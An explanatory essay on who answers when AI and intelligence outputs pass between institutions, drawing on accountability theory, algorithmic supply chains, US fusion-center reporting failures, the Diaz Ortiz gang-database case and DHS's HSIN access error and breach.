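# Who is responsible when AI outputs pass between institutions

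## What changes when an output leaves the institution that made it

Police forces, employers, lenders and public agencies often act on results from AI systems run by other organisations. An *output* is anything a model or automated system produces that someone may act on, such as a match, a score, a flag, an alert or text. While an output stays inside the institution that produced it, a person with a complaint at least knows where to complain. Once it passes to another institution, one institution may have produced it, another may have acted on it, and a company that neither controls may hold the records.

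In an invented case, a company sells software that reads public posts online and flags people who may threaten a port. The customer is a *fusion center*, a US state or local center where agencies pool and share intelligence, usually with federal support. The model flags a crane operator with a score of 0.62 and a note: possible match, confirm identity, for analyst review only. The post behind the flag came from another man with the same name. An analyst at the center emails the crane operator's name and the word "threat" to the port authority, which suspends his dock pass. He loses three weeks' wages. The company stores the record of what the model read and returned, and deletes it after 90 days, ten days before he learns of the flag.

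The company that supplies the system is the *vendor*. The fusion center is the *originator*, the institution that ran the system and first passed its output on. The port authority is a *recipient*, an institution that receives an output and relies on it or passes it on again. The email was the *handoff*, the point at which the output moved from one institution to another. The note beside the score was a *caveat*, a statement about an output's uncertainty or permitted use. The vendor erased a *log*, a record of what a system was asked, what it returned, who used it and when. *Provenance* is broader than a log and covers the whole recorded history of an output, including its source data, the system and people that handled it, and each change they made. Here it would include the change from 0.62 to "threat". *Retention* is how long an output or log is kept, who holds it, and any duty to keep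 or delete it.

The case raises three questions, and the answers may differ. The first is who is responsible for the misuse, since the vendor sold the software to direct analysts' attention and the port authority used its flag to take away a man's pass. The second is who is responsible for naming the wrong man. The third is who is responsible for retention, since the vendor erased the log ten days before the man could ask for it, while the email calling him a threat is still in the port authority's inbox. The misuse is separate from the error, because taking away a pass based on the flag would have been misuse even if the model had picked out the right man. If the port authority had done nothing, the next person to search the wrongly named man would still have found the error.

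"Answering" also covers more than one duty. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For an injured person, it is more useful to separate explaining, correcting and paying, because different institutions may owe each. Only the vendor could have explained the 0.62. The fusion center has to withdraw the flag and the port authority has to restore the pass, and neither can do the other's part. Any of the three might have to pay. Under *joint and several liability*, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, the crane operator could choose the one with money. Proposals for dividing liability differ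 on whether to allow this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so focus on who must compensate and overlook who must explain. A settlement can end a case without anyone explaining what happened, and companies do not often volunteer an explanation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI with the US securities filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either beforehand or in its next filing. Securities filings exist for investors, so the comparison covers only one channel, but it is one of the few where disclosure is both public and compulsory.

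When harm occurs and nobody can make any institution explain it, correct it or pay for it, the result is an *accountability gap*.

### Many hands

Part of the difficulty is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. This is the *problem of many hands*. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each official's act helped cause the outcome and whether the official acted freely.

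Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, separates contributing to an outcome from having to answer for it. One can easily happen without the other. The analyst who left out the note contributed a good deal to the crane operator's trouble and may never hear of it, while the port authority's complaints desk has to answer for it and knows almost nothing about it. Thompson's practical advice is to describe the failure narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of a huge oil spill, but it may be possible to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the port case, it is easy to establish who sent the operator's name without the note, but hard to say who cost him three weeks' wages.

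Thompson concedes that this has limits, because the harm from a large failure can exceed the sum of the individuals' wrongdoing. For the remainder, he would appoint named overseers with a duty to monitor the organisation's structure and get its defects fixed, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. He notes the irony that this creates more hands. Someone must have the authority to appoint these overseers. A government may have it over its own agencies, but quite possibly nobody has it across a private vendor, a state fusion center and a local port authority.

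Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, recount her observation that computer systems usually come from groups or organisations and may include components that others developed. She described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. All of them can arise in the port case, where the vendor can call the flag a glitch and point to its contract, and the port authority can reply that the computer flagged him.

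### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and her co-authors argue that several organisations now work together, each keeping control of the component it provides to the others as a service. This no longer fits the older picture, they argue, in which one organisation builds a product out of parts and ships it. They call the new arrangement an algorithmic supply chain and describe four features of it.

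1. Interdependent actors split production, deployment and use between them. A fault in one service therefore spreads to every application that relies on it, and customers further down may notice only some odd behaviour, with no means of finding out where it began.
2. The actors and the flows of data between them keep changing. A service that detects a face in a video might call a second service to identify the person, and depending on the answer a third to raise an alert. The full chain may become apparent only after it has produced its result.
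3. Major providers have integrated their operations, across markets and also between production and distribution. The same company may supply the model, the servers it runs on and the interface through which customers reach it.
4. Chains are consolidating around a few providers, which in 2023 meant mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A small customer depends on such a provider far more than the provider depends on the customer, and the provider writes the contract accordingly.

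The AI supply chain has continued to consolidate. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80% of the established ties between companies, and concentration has risen since the end of 2023 even as the number of companies grew. US federal agencies and the US military were among the actors furthest downstream, where Cobbe and her co-authors would expect to find the least influence over how a system works. The map counts reported ties rather than money, and the search began from 36 model developers, which favours prominent companies.

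The four features create an *accountability horizon*, the point in a chain beyond which an actor cannot see. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an actor can generally know whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but very little beyond that. The vendor in the port case knows the fusion center but not the port authority. The port authority knows the fusion center but may not know that software was involved. The horizon also hides information about parties an actor can name. A provider knows how it built the model but lacks the context of its use, while a customer knows the use but usually cannot inspect the model or its testing. Assessing the risk requires both kinds of knowledge, and often no single party has both.

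An institution also cannot tell which records to keep, or in what form, if it does not know who may later demand an account from it. Checking customers' identities and purposes, as banks already do, would help a provider see one or two steps further along the chain, but Cobbe and her co-authors do not think this limited visibility is easy to overcome.

Later work explains why users may not know about the risks in the systems they use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may never learn of a risk that a supplier built in. The supplier may keep it quiet, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know of it. Or the risk may arise only when one supplier's technology is combined with another's, in which case openness would not solve the problem. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup.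 Different sets of components can produce systems that behave the same way, so nobody can work out the components from the behaviour. A reviewer of Cobbe's paper at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, drew the legal consequence that it may be impossible to say which entity, or which combination of entities, caused a given output.

Nguyen and colleagues take this furthest. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that in some arrangements no effort can produce accountability unless the arrangement itself changes, because no actor exists who could explain, accept judgment and bear consequences. That may well be right about an autonomous agent whose operator nobody can identify. But in the port case, three identifiable institutions could all answer questions if they had kept the records and had a duty to reply, so gaps of that sort should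 not be excused as impossible to close.

### Engineers who placed responsibility elsewhere

The horizon concerns what people in a chain can see. Whether they feel responsible for what lies beyond it is a separate question, which Widder and Nafus (2022) studied before the present generation of AI systems. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, they interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open source projects on four continents. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always saw dealing with it as the job of somebody else in the chain.

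Engineers disagreed about where their responsibility ended, depending on their position in the chain. One near the top, who worked on general tools, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment for a customer who then produces gun barrels. He didn't see how he could prevent the harm, since "I didn't make the gun." Halfway down, an engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components said he wasn't responsible for the framework he had built on, and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Even near the bottom, a technical lead who built virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers stood between him and the users.

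Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand how anyone else's part works. Modularity makes large systems possible, but Widder (2023) argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that it also fractures the knowledge people would need to feel responsible. Still, worries about reputation, concern for customers and awkward questions from friends all made people consider the consequences of their work. One engineer's team kept putting off a project to track garment workers' movements until the client gave up.

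The study's 27 participants built systems and described their own attitudes; none were police officers or personnel managers. Some of what the study describes has since changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and companies had made responsible AI work more routine, but practitioners often still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well.

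### Four losses at a handoff

An AI output can move between institutions intact. But if an analyst retypes a name, or exports a spreadsheet without its last columns, the receiving institution gets the conclusion without its context.

The caveat is the easiest part of an output to drop, because the message still makes sense without it. If "Possible match, 0.62, confirm identity" is shortened to "Threat", the recipient has no reason to check the identity before acting. The originator can later say, truthfully, that its output included the caveat.

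Losing the source causes a different kind of harm. The crane operator cannot rebut a post that nobody will show him, and the port authority cannot see that its author lives in another state. People can also mistake copies for corroboration. Suppose the fusion center sends the same email to a customs office, which then issues its own warning. The port authority now has warnings from two agencies, both based on one post by the wrong man. If the vendor discovers the mistake, it will not know whom to tell. Technical records of origin that travel with the output are meant to prevent these problems.

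A purpose limit is a kind of caveat, but it needs separate treatment because an output can be as accurate as its maker promised and still be unfit for a new use. Suppose that five in every hundred flags at the crane operator's score point to a real threat. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each of a hundred flags finds five threats in about two working days, which may be worth the time. A port authority that suspends a pass for each of those flags puts 95 harmless people out of work. The model and its error rate are the same in both places, but the use has changed, and the vendor, two steps away, had no chance to object.

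If the recipient's copy of the flag arrives without a deletion date, nobody at the port authority has a reason to remove it, and the crane operator could lose his next pass as well because of a stale flag. If the log is deleted before the flag, the only evidence that could test the accusation is gone. Logs may also contain little about someone in his position. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey in which 41% of responses from organisations mentioned recording information about the users of their algorithmic systems, and only 9% mentioned other people affected by the outcomes. Keeping every log for ever would be a poor solution because, according to the same study, state agencies can also use records made for accountability for surveillance. The crane operator needed only a log that was kept at least as long as the flag.

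## Fusion center reports: how errors were repeated and records kept

American police and intelligence agencies were passing errors to one another long before they used AI, and fusion centers provide some of the best-documented cases. People wrote the reports discussed here, and many of these writers were intelligence officers whom the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had posted to the centers. The reports are a useful precedent for AI outputs because Senate investigators could read the drafts, including those that DHS had rejected.

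Most of the centers date from the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They were meant to help agencies predict and prevent the next attack by gathering information from many sources and sharing it widely. The Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy institute at New York University and a persistent critic of the centers, counted 80 of them in *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022). State and local police supply most of the staff, who work beside health officials, the National Guard and selected private companies. DHS contributes grants, personnel and access to federal data, but federal grants made up only about a third of the centers' funding in 2017.

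No single law created the fusion center network or defined its job. To attract agencies that saw little terrorism in their area, the centers widened their mission to "all crimes" and later to "all hazards". According to the Brennan Center, no federal body accepts responsibility for overseeing them. A federal officer might work in a state building, write up something a local policeman had seen, and send the report to Washington for others to check.

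### The Senate investigation

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years investigating fusion centers and published its report in October 2012. Its staff traced the 610 draft reports that officers at the centers filed with DHS from April 2009 to April 2010. DHS reviewers cancelled 188 of them, or 31%, before publication, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might break rules protecting privacy and civil liberties. One cancelled draft was about a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members how to behave if the police stopped them. A reviewer pointed out that nothing in the advice was illegal.

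The 188 cancellations reflect badly on the writers but fairly well on the reviewers, who stopped those drafts from going further. Even among the 386 unclassified reports that were published, the subcommittee could connect only 94 in any way with terrorism. It found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop a plot.

A DHS spokesman called the findings "out of date, inaccurate and misleading" and said the investigators had refused to look at relevant intelligence, according to FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers*. Peter King, who chaired the House homeland security committee, complained that the subcommittee had ignored important contributions by the centers. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that the subcommittee's own parent committee had also denounced the report, in a statement that credited the centers with a "significant role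 in many recent terrorism cases."

These replies are partly fair. The newest drafts in the sample were two and a half years old when the subcommittee published its report. Reports filed with DHS are also only part of a center's work. If an analyst in Ohio phones a useful tip to the FBI, a count of filed reports will miss it. But the replies address how useful the centers were, and a useful center can still repeat a falsehood. The subcommittee's best example of a center doing so was less than a year old at publication.

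### The Illinois water pump

In June 2011 a small public water district near Springfield, Illinois, wanted a contractor to look at its control system. He was on holiday in Russia, so he logged in from there. Five months later one of the district's pumps burned out. A technician checked the system's log to find out why and noticed a login from a Russian internet address.

The log correctly recorded a login from Russia, with the contractor's user name beside the address. Nobody who read the log knew why he had logged in.

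1. The state fusion center in Illinois reported that a hacker in Russia had used stolen credentials to break into the control system and had damaged the pump.
2. DHS intelligence officials issued a report of their own, which relied on the Illinois report and presented the attack as fact.
3. DHS included the claim, still as fact, in a daily intelligence briefing that reached Congress and other intelligence agencies.
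4. Investigators from DHS and the FBI examined the system and found no intrusion. The pump had simply burned out.

Neither the Illinois center nor the DHS intelligence office phoned the contractor before publishing. At each handoff, the claim reached more senior readers and was stated with less doubt, although nobody had added any evidence.

The finding of no intrusion became public before the end of November, but the intelligence officials did not correct their report or the briefing. They told the subcommittee that they did not need to because neither was "finished intelligence", meaning information that analysts have evaluated and put into context.

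There is a reasonable case for sending out unfinished reports. If a foreign hacker really had been wrecking pumps, other water districts would have needed a warning within hours, and waiting for certainty would have delayed it too long. An agency that publishes early will sometimes be wrong, so it should tell readers when a claim is unchecked and tell them if it turns out to be false. DHS did neither: it presented the attack to members of Congress as fact, and only later brought up the report's unfinished status, as the reason for not correcting the mistake.

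The Illinois center seems to have jumped to a conclusion, and DHS seems to have trusted it. In another case, during the unrest in Minneapolis in 2020, the FBI circulated a source's warning of a possible car bomb attack on the National Guard, along with an analyst's doubts about it. No attack took place. According to reporting that the Brennan Center for Justice cites, the Minnesota fusion center had removed the doubts before passing the warning on, presenting a speculative threat as a definite one.

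### How a copy passes for corroboration

The Illinois report, the DHS report and the briefing all relied on the same piece of evidence, a line in a log.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of pump failures are sabotage and that a suspicious foreign login turns up 20 times as often when a pump has been sabotaged as when it has not. The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 99. Under Bayes's rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, we multiply those odds by 20 to get 20 to 99. The probability of sabotage is then 20 divided by 119, or about 17%. That is high enough to justify a telephone call, but the sabotage story is still much more likely to be false than true.

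If a second agency repeats the story, the evidence hasn't changed and the probability should stay at 17%. But a reader who mistakes the repetition for an independent discovery would multiply the odds by 20 again, making them 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. Treating the briefing as a third discovery would raise the probability to almost 99%.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pump failures are sabotage, and the login appears in 80 of those and in 396 of the 9,900 innocent failures. The state center then has 476 alarming cases, of which 80 are real. If DHS repeats whatever the center sends, it has the same 476 cases and the same 80 real ones. To justify an 80% probability of sabotage, someone would have to run an independent test of the same quality, which would pick out 64 of the 80 real cases and only about 16 of the 396 false ones.

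Real agencies usually do something between copying a report and testing it. If DHS had made a few calls and rejected half the false stories while keeping all the true ones, its report would have doubled the odds, to 40 to 99, and the probability would have been about 29%. So a recipient needs to know what the second agency did besides read the first agency's report, which can't be learned from an official letterhead.

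In June 2020, Maine's fusion center sent local police departments alerts from DHS and the FBI about piles of bricks that someone was supposedly leaving around the country for rioters to use. The warning came from a far-right social media account, but an officer could reasonably have thought that three agencies vouched for it. The Brennan Center for Justice also describes how false warnings about "antifa arsonists" starting wildfires kept spreading through the fusion center network after some people inside it had tried to debunk them.

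### Why DHS punished nobody

The subcommittee found that officers who repeatedly filed useless or possibly unlawful drafts faced no sanction. It attributed this to how DHS had arranged the work.

The officers who wrote the drafts and the reviewers who read them had separate chains of command. A reviewer could cancel a draft but could not discipline its author. The author's superiors could, but they set quotas for the number of reports and did not evaluate their quality. Bad reports could therefore keep coming even if no one was especially careless. An officer with a quota to meet had reason to write up the motorcycle club's leaflet, because he would not be penalized for a cancelled draft but might be for filing nothing that month.

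Thompson wanted named overseers to watch for and repair this kind of structural defect. DHS had some warning, since a 2010 assessment had found widespread deficiencies in the centers' basic ability to share counterterrorism information, but it did not give the assessment to Congress. When the subcommittee asked for it, FCW reported, DHS first denied that the assessment existed, then disputed whether it could share it, and finally handed over a copy. The subcommittee also blamed Congress for missing the worst problems despite holding many oversight hearings.

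DHS's main remedy was to add a review of drafts by lawyers and by privacy and civil liberties officials before publication. This probably stopped many of the 188, but it was slow. Reports that DHS published in June 2009 had taken 104 days on average, and few warnings are still useful after that long. Good drafts had to wait in the same queue as bad ones, and the queue kept filling because the reviewers' objections did little to change what the authors sent in.

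The extra review also covered only one route, and the water pump story took a different one. The state center issued a report, DHS analysts picked it up, and the story reached Congress in the same month that the pump failed.

### Cancelled drafts and the 180-day rule

DHS kept drafts for a year or more after cancelling their publication. The intelligence office's own guidelines let it hold information about Americans for up to 180 days while deciding whether it was entitled to keep it. After that, the office had to delete the information unless it had a valid reason to keep it. Reviewers had cancelled 40 of the 188 drafts after raising concerns about privacy or civil liberties. At least some of those cancellations look very much like the decision the office had 180 days to make.

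Its justification was that it might need the drafts for audits. The subcommittee found that there had been no audits.

The justification has some merit. If DHS had deleted every cancelled draft on time, the Senate investigators would have had far fewer to read, and perhaps nobody could have established that 40 of them raised such concerns. That would have made it harder to hold the agency accountable for its mistakes. But DHS could have kept the drafts out of analysts' reach by moving them to a sealed archive, open only to auditors and with a fixed deletion date, and then carried out an audit before that date. Instead, it kept the drafts without the scrutiny that was supposed to justify keeping them, and the people named in them bore the risk.

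People named in stored reports also face the risk that those records will be stolen or exposed. In 2020 hackers broke into the systems of a company that worked for fusion centers and exposed hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from the FBI, DHS and other agencies. In 2023 a shared DHS intelligence portal was open to users who should not have had access. Deleting a record prevents it from leaking later, but people cannot request the deletion of a draft they don't know exists.

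### A gang score in immigration court

The reports discussed so far were written in prose. Boston police used a points system to turn their observations into a score, which is closer to what a model produces. The score later determined the outcome of an asylum case.

Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador in 2015, at sixteen, and went to live with his uncle in East Boston. Federal agents arrested him in August 2018 in an operation against MS-13, a violent gang active in both countries. Apart from his detention at the border, he had never been arrested before, and nobody had observed him taking part in gang activity. He applied for asylum and testified that members of MS-13 had beaten him with a baseball bat and threatened to kill him unless he gave up his evangelical Christian beliefs and joined them. The government responded with a package of documents from Boston's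 Gang Assessment Database that described him as a verified member of MS-13.

The Boston Regional Intelligence Center, a city police unit that also serves as the region's fusion center, maintains the database, and DHS had access to it. Judge Lipez (2022), in *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland*, described the scoring rules at the time. A gang tattoo added eight points, and each recorded contact with a "known" gang member or associate added two. A person with six points was classified as a gang associate and a person with ten as a member, and Diaz Ortiz had 21.

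| Date | Points | What officers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | 2 | Smoking marijuana in an alley with another teenager, whom the police report did not identify as a gang member |
| 13 September 2017 | 2 | Smoking marijuana on some front steps with a teenager whom police called a known member |
| 28 November 2017 | 5 | Standing in a group of boys when a masked student, whom school police considered a member, walked up to them |
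| 3 April 2018 | 2 | Skipping school and smoking marijuana in a park with a teenager who had a baseball bat in his trouser leg |
| 28 May 2018 | 2 | "Loitering" with three teenagers whom the officer took for members |
| 1 June 2018 | 4 | Two encounters: one outside a building where a boy in the group lived, and one in which officers wrongly believed that a companion was wanted |
| 21 June 2018 | 2 | Sitting in a stadium after hours with four teenagers, three of them listed as gang associates |
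| 1 August 2018 | 2 | Leaving a park with two teenagers, with a bicycle chain and padlock in his backpack |

Diaz Ortiz received all his points for the company he kept. Under these rules, the label could spread from one person to the next. Three recorded meetings with a gang member made a boy an associate. Contact with an associate also scored two points, so three recorded meetings with that boy could make his friends associates too, even if none of them had committed a crime. Diaz Ortiz's lawyers argued that the system could criminalise ordinary teenage behaviour, such as spending time with others of the same ethnicity.

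The total also repeats the error of the water pump calculation. Adding points for each sighting works the same way as multiplying the odds for each report, and it is valid only if each sighting adds new information. A teenager who meets the same schoolmates every week will reach ten points in five weeks if an officer is there each time, even though the fifth sighting reveals little about him that wasn't known after the first. Sixteen reports and bulletins in the database involved him, but some encounters had produced both a report and a bulletin, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

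Other claims in the package went further than the records supported. The officer who stopped him on 3 April 2018 wrote that he was a verified gang member with a history of carrying weapons. At the time he had nine points, one fewer than membership required, and no earlier report in the package mentioned him having a weapon.

The claim that Diaz Ortiz carried weapons rested on one bicycle chain and one padlock, from one afternoon. He told the officers in August that he used the chain to lock his bicycle, and nothing in the package suggested that he had ever used it for anything else. Sean Connolly, a DHS special agent, noted on a bulletin about the stop that MS-13 members commonly carried large metal chains with locks for use in assaults. In his memorandum for the immigration case, Connolly wrote that police had documented Diaz Ortiz carrying "common MS-13 gang related weapons", in the plural.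 The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, then concluded that the reports consistently indicated that he "carried gang-related weapons."

DHS was, as Lipez put it, "merely the final link in a chain of reporting" that began with Boston officers stopping people on the street. But a reader of Connolly's memorandum could easily have taken it for the result of a federal investigation. The government did not explain the chain to the immigration judge, and the appeals court had to reconstruct it from public sources.

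Thomas Nolan, a professor who had been a Boston police officer for 27 years, testified on behalf of Diaz Ortiz, whose name he said should never have been in the database. Federal regulations bar agencies that run shared criminal intelligence systems from keeping information about a person without reasonable suspicion that he is involved in crime. But Boston's officers could record a conversation without that suspicion if they had a "legitimate intelligence purpose", and speaking to someone known to be associated with a gang met that standard. By Nolan's account, officers could lawfully take such notes for local use, but it was improper to keep them in a database that other agencies could search.

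The immigration judge admitted the package without giving reasons, then used it against the rest of the testimony. Diaz Ortiz had said that a Christian could not belong to MS-13. Because the judge thought Diaz Ortiz probably did belong to MS-13, he doubted that Diaz Ortiz was a Christian and rejected a claim that depended on his being one. The Board upheld the decision without addressing Nolan's point that the "known" members in the reports might have been labeled in the same way. It did find it significant that Diaz Ortiz had produced no evidence that the Boston police had removed him from the database as unlawfully included, in effect treating the fact that the police had kept the entry as a reason to believe it.

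In 2020 a divided panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had upheld the denial of asylum. The majority relied partly on an inconsistency in Diaz Ortiz's testimony about the padlock. He had agreed, under questioning, that he travelled only by train, and later said that he used a bicycle when he lived in East Boston. The transcript gives the majority's view some support, though he had also told the judge that he did not take the train when he lived there. Appeals courts are supposed to leave findings of this kind alone if substantial evidence supports them, even where they might have decided differently.

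The full court withdrew that ruling and reheard the case. In January 2022 it ruled for Diaz Ortiz, by five votes to two according to Newsweek. It held that substantial evidence did not support the finding that he was not credible, because that finding relied mainly on a database with "an erratic point system built on unsubstantiated inferences". It sent the case back for new immigration proceedings. Philip Torrey, whose Harvard Law School clinic had supported Diaz Ortiz as a friend of the court, expected the decision to significantly undercut the use of gang packages in Boston. He also expected advocates elsewhere to cite it.

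The Boston police had changed their rule in June 2021. Reports of street encounters could no longer be the only basis for listing someone, and the threshold became ten points for everybody. It is unclear whether this would have helped Diaz Ortiz. Sixteen of his points came from such encounters, but the police had entered the five from the school incident as information from an investigation or surveillance, although the school officers had only seen him in a group.

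By the time he won, Diaz Ortiz had been back in El Salvador for two and a half years. His case was against the US Attorney General, so the court could order the immigration authorities to hear him again. The Boston police, who had given him the 21 points, were not a party, so the court could not make them explain the score or remove his name from the database.

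## A shared intelligence portal opened to the wrong users

Diaz Ortiz's database entry harmed him because a second agency could search records the first had compiled. Agencies that share a database therefore need rules about who may see its records. In the spring of 2023, DHS accidentally removed one of its own access restrictions for 57 days.

DHS uses the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) to exchange sensitive but unclassified material with other federal agencies, state and local police, foreign partners and private companies. Each section of the network has its own access rules. The DHS intelligence office runs HSIN-Intel, a section reserved for vetted intelligence professionals from government agencies. Members can read a library of "products", the office's word for its reports, bulletins and newsletters.

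The details are public because the Brennan Center for Justice obtained the office's internal inquiry through the Freedom of Information Act, according to Security Magazine. In *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (2024), Kenneth Wainstein, then head of the intelligence office, ordered a remedy based on that inquiry.

On 15 March 2023 a contract developer trying to fix a warning banner about permissions changed access to HSIN-Intel from a limited group to "everyone", which let any HSIN user read the library. The developer had no experience with HSIN and didn't fully understand what the change would do. The inquiry doesn't mention anyone else checking the change before it took effect. Staff discovered the error on 9 May, during a study of how customers used the library, and DHS corrected it on 11 May.

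### What the access log showed

HSIN had logged the visits, so the office could list each of its products that unapproved users had opened, how many times they had opened it, and what kind of users they were. Unapproved users had viewed 439 products a total of 1,525 times.

| Type of user | Views | Share | Could they have had access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 437 | 29% | Most could have applied to join HSIN-Intel |
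| State and local | 524 | 34% | Most could have applied to join HSIN-Intel |
| Private sector | 518 | 34% | Not to HSIN-Intel, but many may have been entitled to the products through other parts of HSIN |
| Non-US citizens | 46 | 3% | As for the private sector |

Without the log, DHS could have said only that anyone on the network might have read anything in the library. TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026) later described the error as allowing thousands of unauthorised users to view intelligence reports. Thousands may well have been able to, but the office's products were viewed 1,525 times, so at most 1,525 people viewed them, and probably far fewer, since one person can open several reports. The inquiry is inconsistent about whether it is counting views or users, giving 437 federal views in one place and 437 federal users in another.

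Several findings make the totals less alarming. The unapproved users could not download or save anything. The non-US citizens looked almost entirely at products about cybersecurity, which was also the subject of 39% of all products opened. Most of the government users could have requested access the usual way.

But a person who cannot save a page can still photograph the screen, and someone who is eligible to apply has not yet passed the application check. The office's guidelines allow it to share intelligence only if it reasonably believes that doing so serves one of its missions. For information about a "US person" (a citizen, permanent resident, company or association), the office must also reasonably believe that sharing it will help the recipients do a lawful part of their own work. Nobody had made either judgment about the people the developer let in, so the oversight officer who ran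 the inquiry found that the error, although unintentional, had violated the guidelines.

The log recorded who had read a product but not whom the product was about, so DHS would have had to find those people's names in the products to warn them.

The 439 products all belonged to the DHS intelligence office. Security Magazine noted that the inquiry did not assess the impact on the many other agencies that rely on the hub to share their information. A police department that had posted its own report could not learn from the inquiry whether an unauthorized user had opened it. The log might have shown this if someone had checked, but the inquiry did not cover the whole library.

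### The missing personal-data marks

Products that named people should have been quicker to find, because authors posting a product had to tick boxes stating whether it contained personally identifiable information and whether it contained information about US persons. A private US citizen's name belongs in both categories, a US company's name only in the second, and a foreigner's name may belong only in the first.

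The oversight officer's staff read all 439 products and found US-person information in 29 of them, 16 about companies or groups and 13 that named individuals. The staff also found 12 products that named US persons without the proper personal-data mark. In one, the author had correctly ticked the box for US persons but left the personal-data box blank. A name counts as personal data even if it is already public, but according to the inquiry, many of the office's staff believed that only sensitive details such as social security numbers count.

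Twelve mistakes in 439 products is an error rate of less than 3%, which is misleadingly low because most of the products named no US individual and so gave the author little chance to go wrong. A manager who checked a random sample might still be satisfied. But the 12 mistakes probably all came from the 13 products that did name individuals. If so, the mark was missing from 12 of those 13, and anyone who had used the marks to decide whom to warn would have found one product and missed the other 12.

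One report included a social media post about a law enforcement officer. The post gave the officer's home address, private telephone numbers and badge number, along with the names, dates of birth, addresses and telephone numbers of the officer's relatives and girlfriend. The post was already public, but DHS had copied it and then opened the copy to people who had no approval to see it. If the officer had persuaded the social media company to delete the post, the copy in HSIN-Intel would have remained.

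### Who investigated, and what they ordered

On 12 May, the day after DHS closed the gap, the intelligence office's lawyer reported it to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board. A superior advised the oversight officer to hold off starting work while the DHS privacy office looked into a possible breach of personal data.

More than two months later, on 18 July, the officer asked the privacy office for an update, only because the lawyers needed one for their quarterly report to the board. The privacy office replied that the impact was minimal to low and that DHS did not need to notify anyone. The officer realized that the privacy office had not reviewed any of the products. It had assumed that the only personal data at risk belonged to HSIN's account holders, and so had overlooked the people the products were about.

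The officer opened a separate inquiry on 26 July and had two fairly junior employees read the products. At ten minutes per product, one person could have read all 439 in about two working weeks. The interviews and legal analysis took longer, and the officer reported on 28 February 2024.

Wainstein ordered the remedy on 9 May 2024, exactly a year after staff found the error. He told the oversight program's acting director to prepare a message explaining to staff the differences between personal data, sensitive personal data and US-person information. He also asked for a progress report within six months and sent copies of the findings to the heads of privacy and civil rights at DHS.

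The message dealt with the labels, and the memorandum recommending the remedy left the permission error to a review by the office's technology staff, who may have made useful changes. The message seems a weak fix for the labeling problem, because the oversight officer's team was already regularly correcting the same misunderstanding in conversations with staff. Software that searched each product for names and flagged an empty box would probably have caught more. Wainstein's order also didn't change the privacy office's decision on notification, so it assigned nobody to tell the people named in the 13 products.

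### The 2026 breach

DHS could reconstruct the 2023 exposure because nobody involved had tried to hide it. Three years later, intruders broke into the same network and deleted logs.

HSIN had been hacked before. FCW's *Information-sharing platform hacked* (2009) described a brief intrusion in late March 2009 and a more extensive one in early April. In 2026, the first signs of an intrusion appeared around the middle of May. Analysts dismissed them twice, according to DiMolfetta's *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (2026). DHS declared a breach on 4 June, about three weeks after the first alert. By then, the attackers had altered files on the servers, installed hidden ways back in and stolen files containing login credentials, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026).

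A security alert is also an output, and the analysts took this one too lightly. Security teams see many false alarms, so dismissing an alert is not necessarily careless. But if new activity by the intruders set off the second alert, it was new evidence, unlike the DHS report that repeated the Illinois center's story about the water pump. In that case, the analysts should have been less willing to accept an innocent explanation the second time.

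The network carries details of "persons of interest" and security plans for major events, including the football World Cup that the United States was hosting at the time. In July investigators still did not know who the attackers were or whether they had copied anything, and the missing logs made it harder to find out. An agency can reduce the risk of losing logs by sending each entry immediately to a separate system that an intruder on the first cannot alter.

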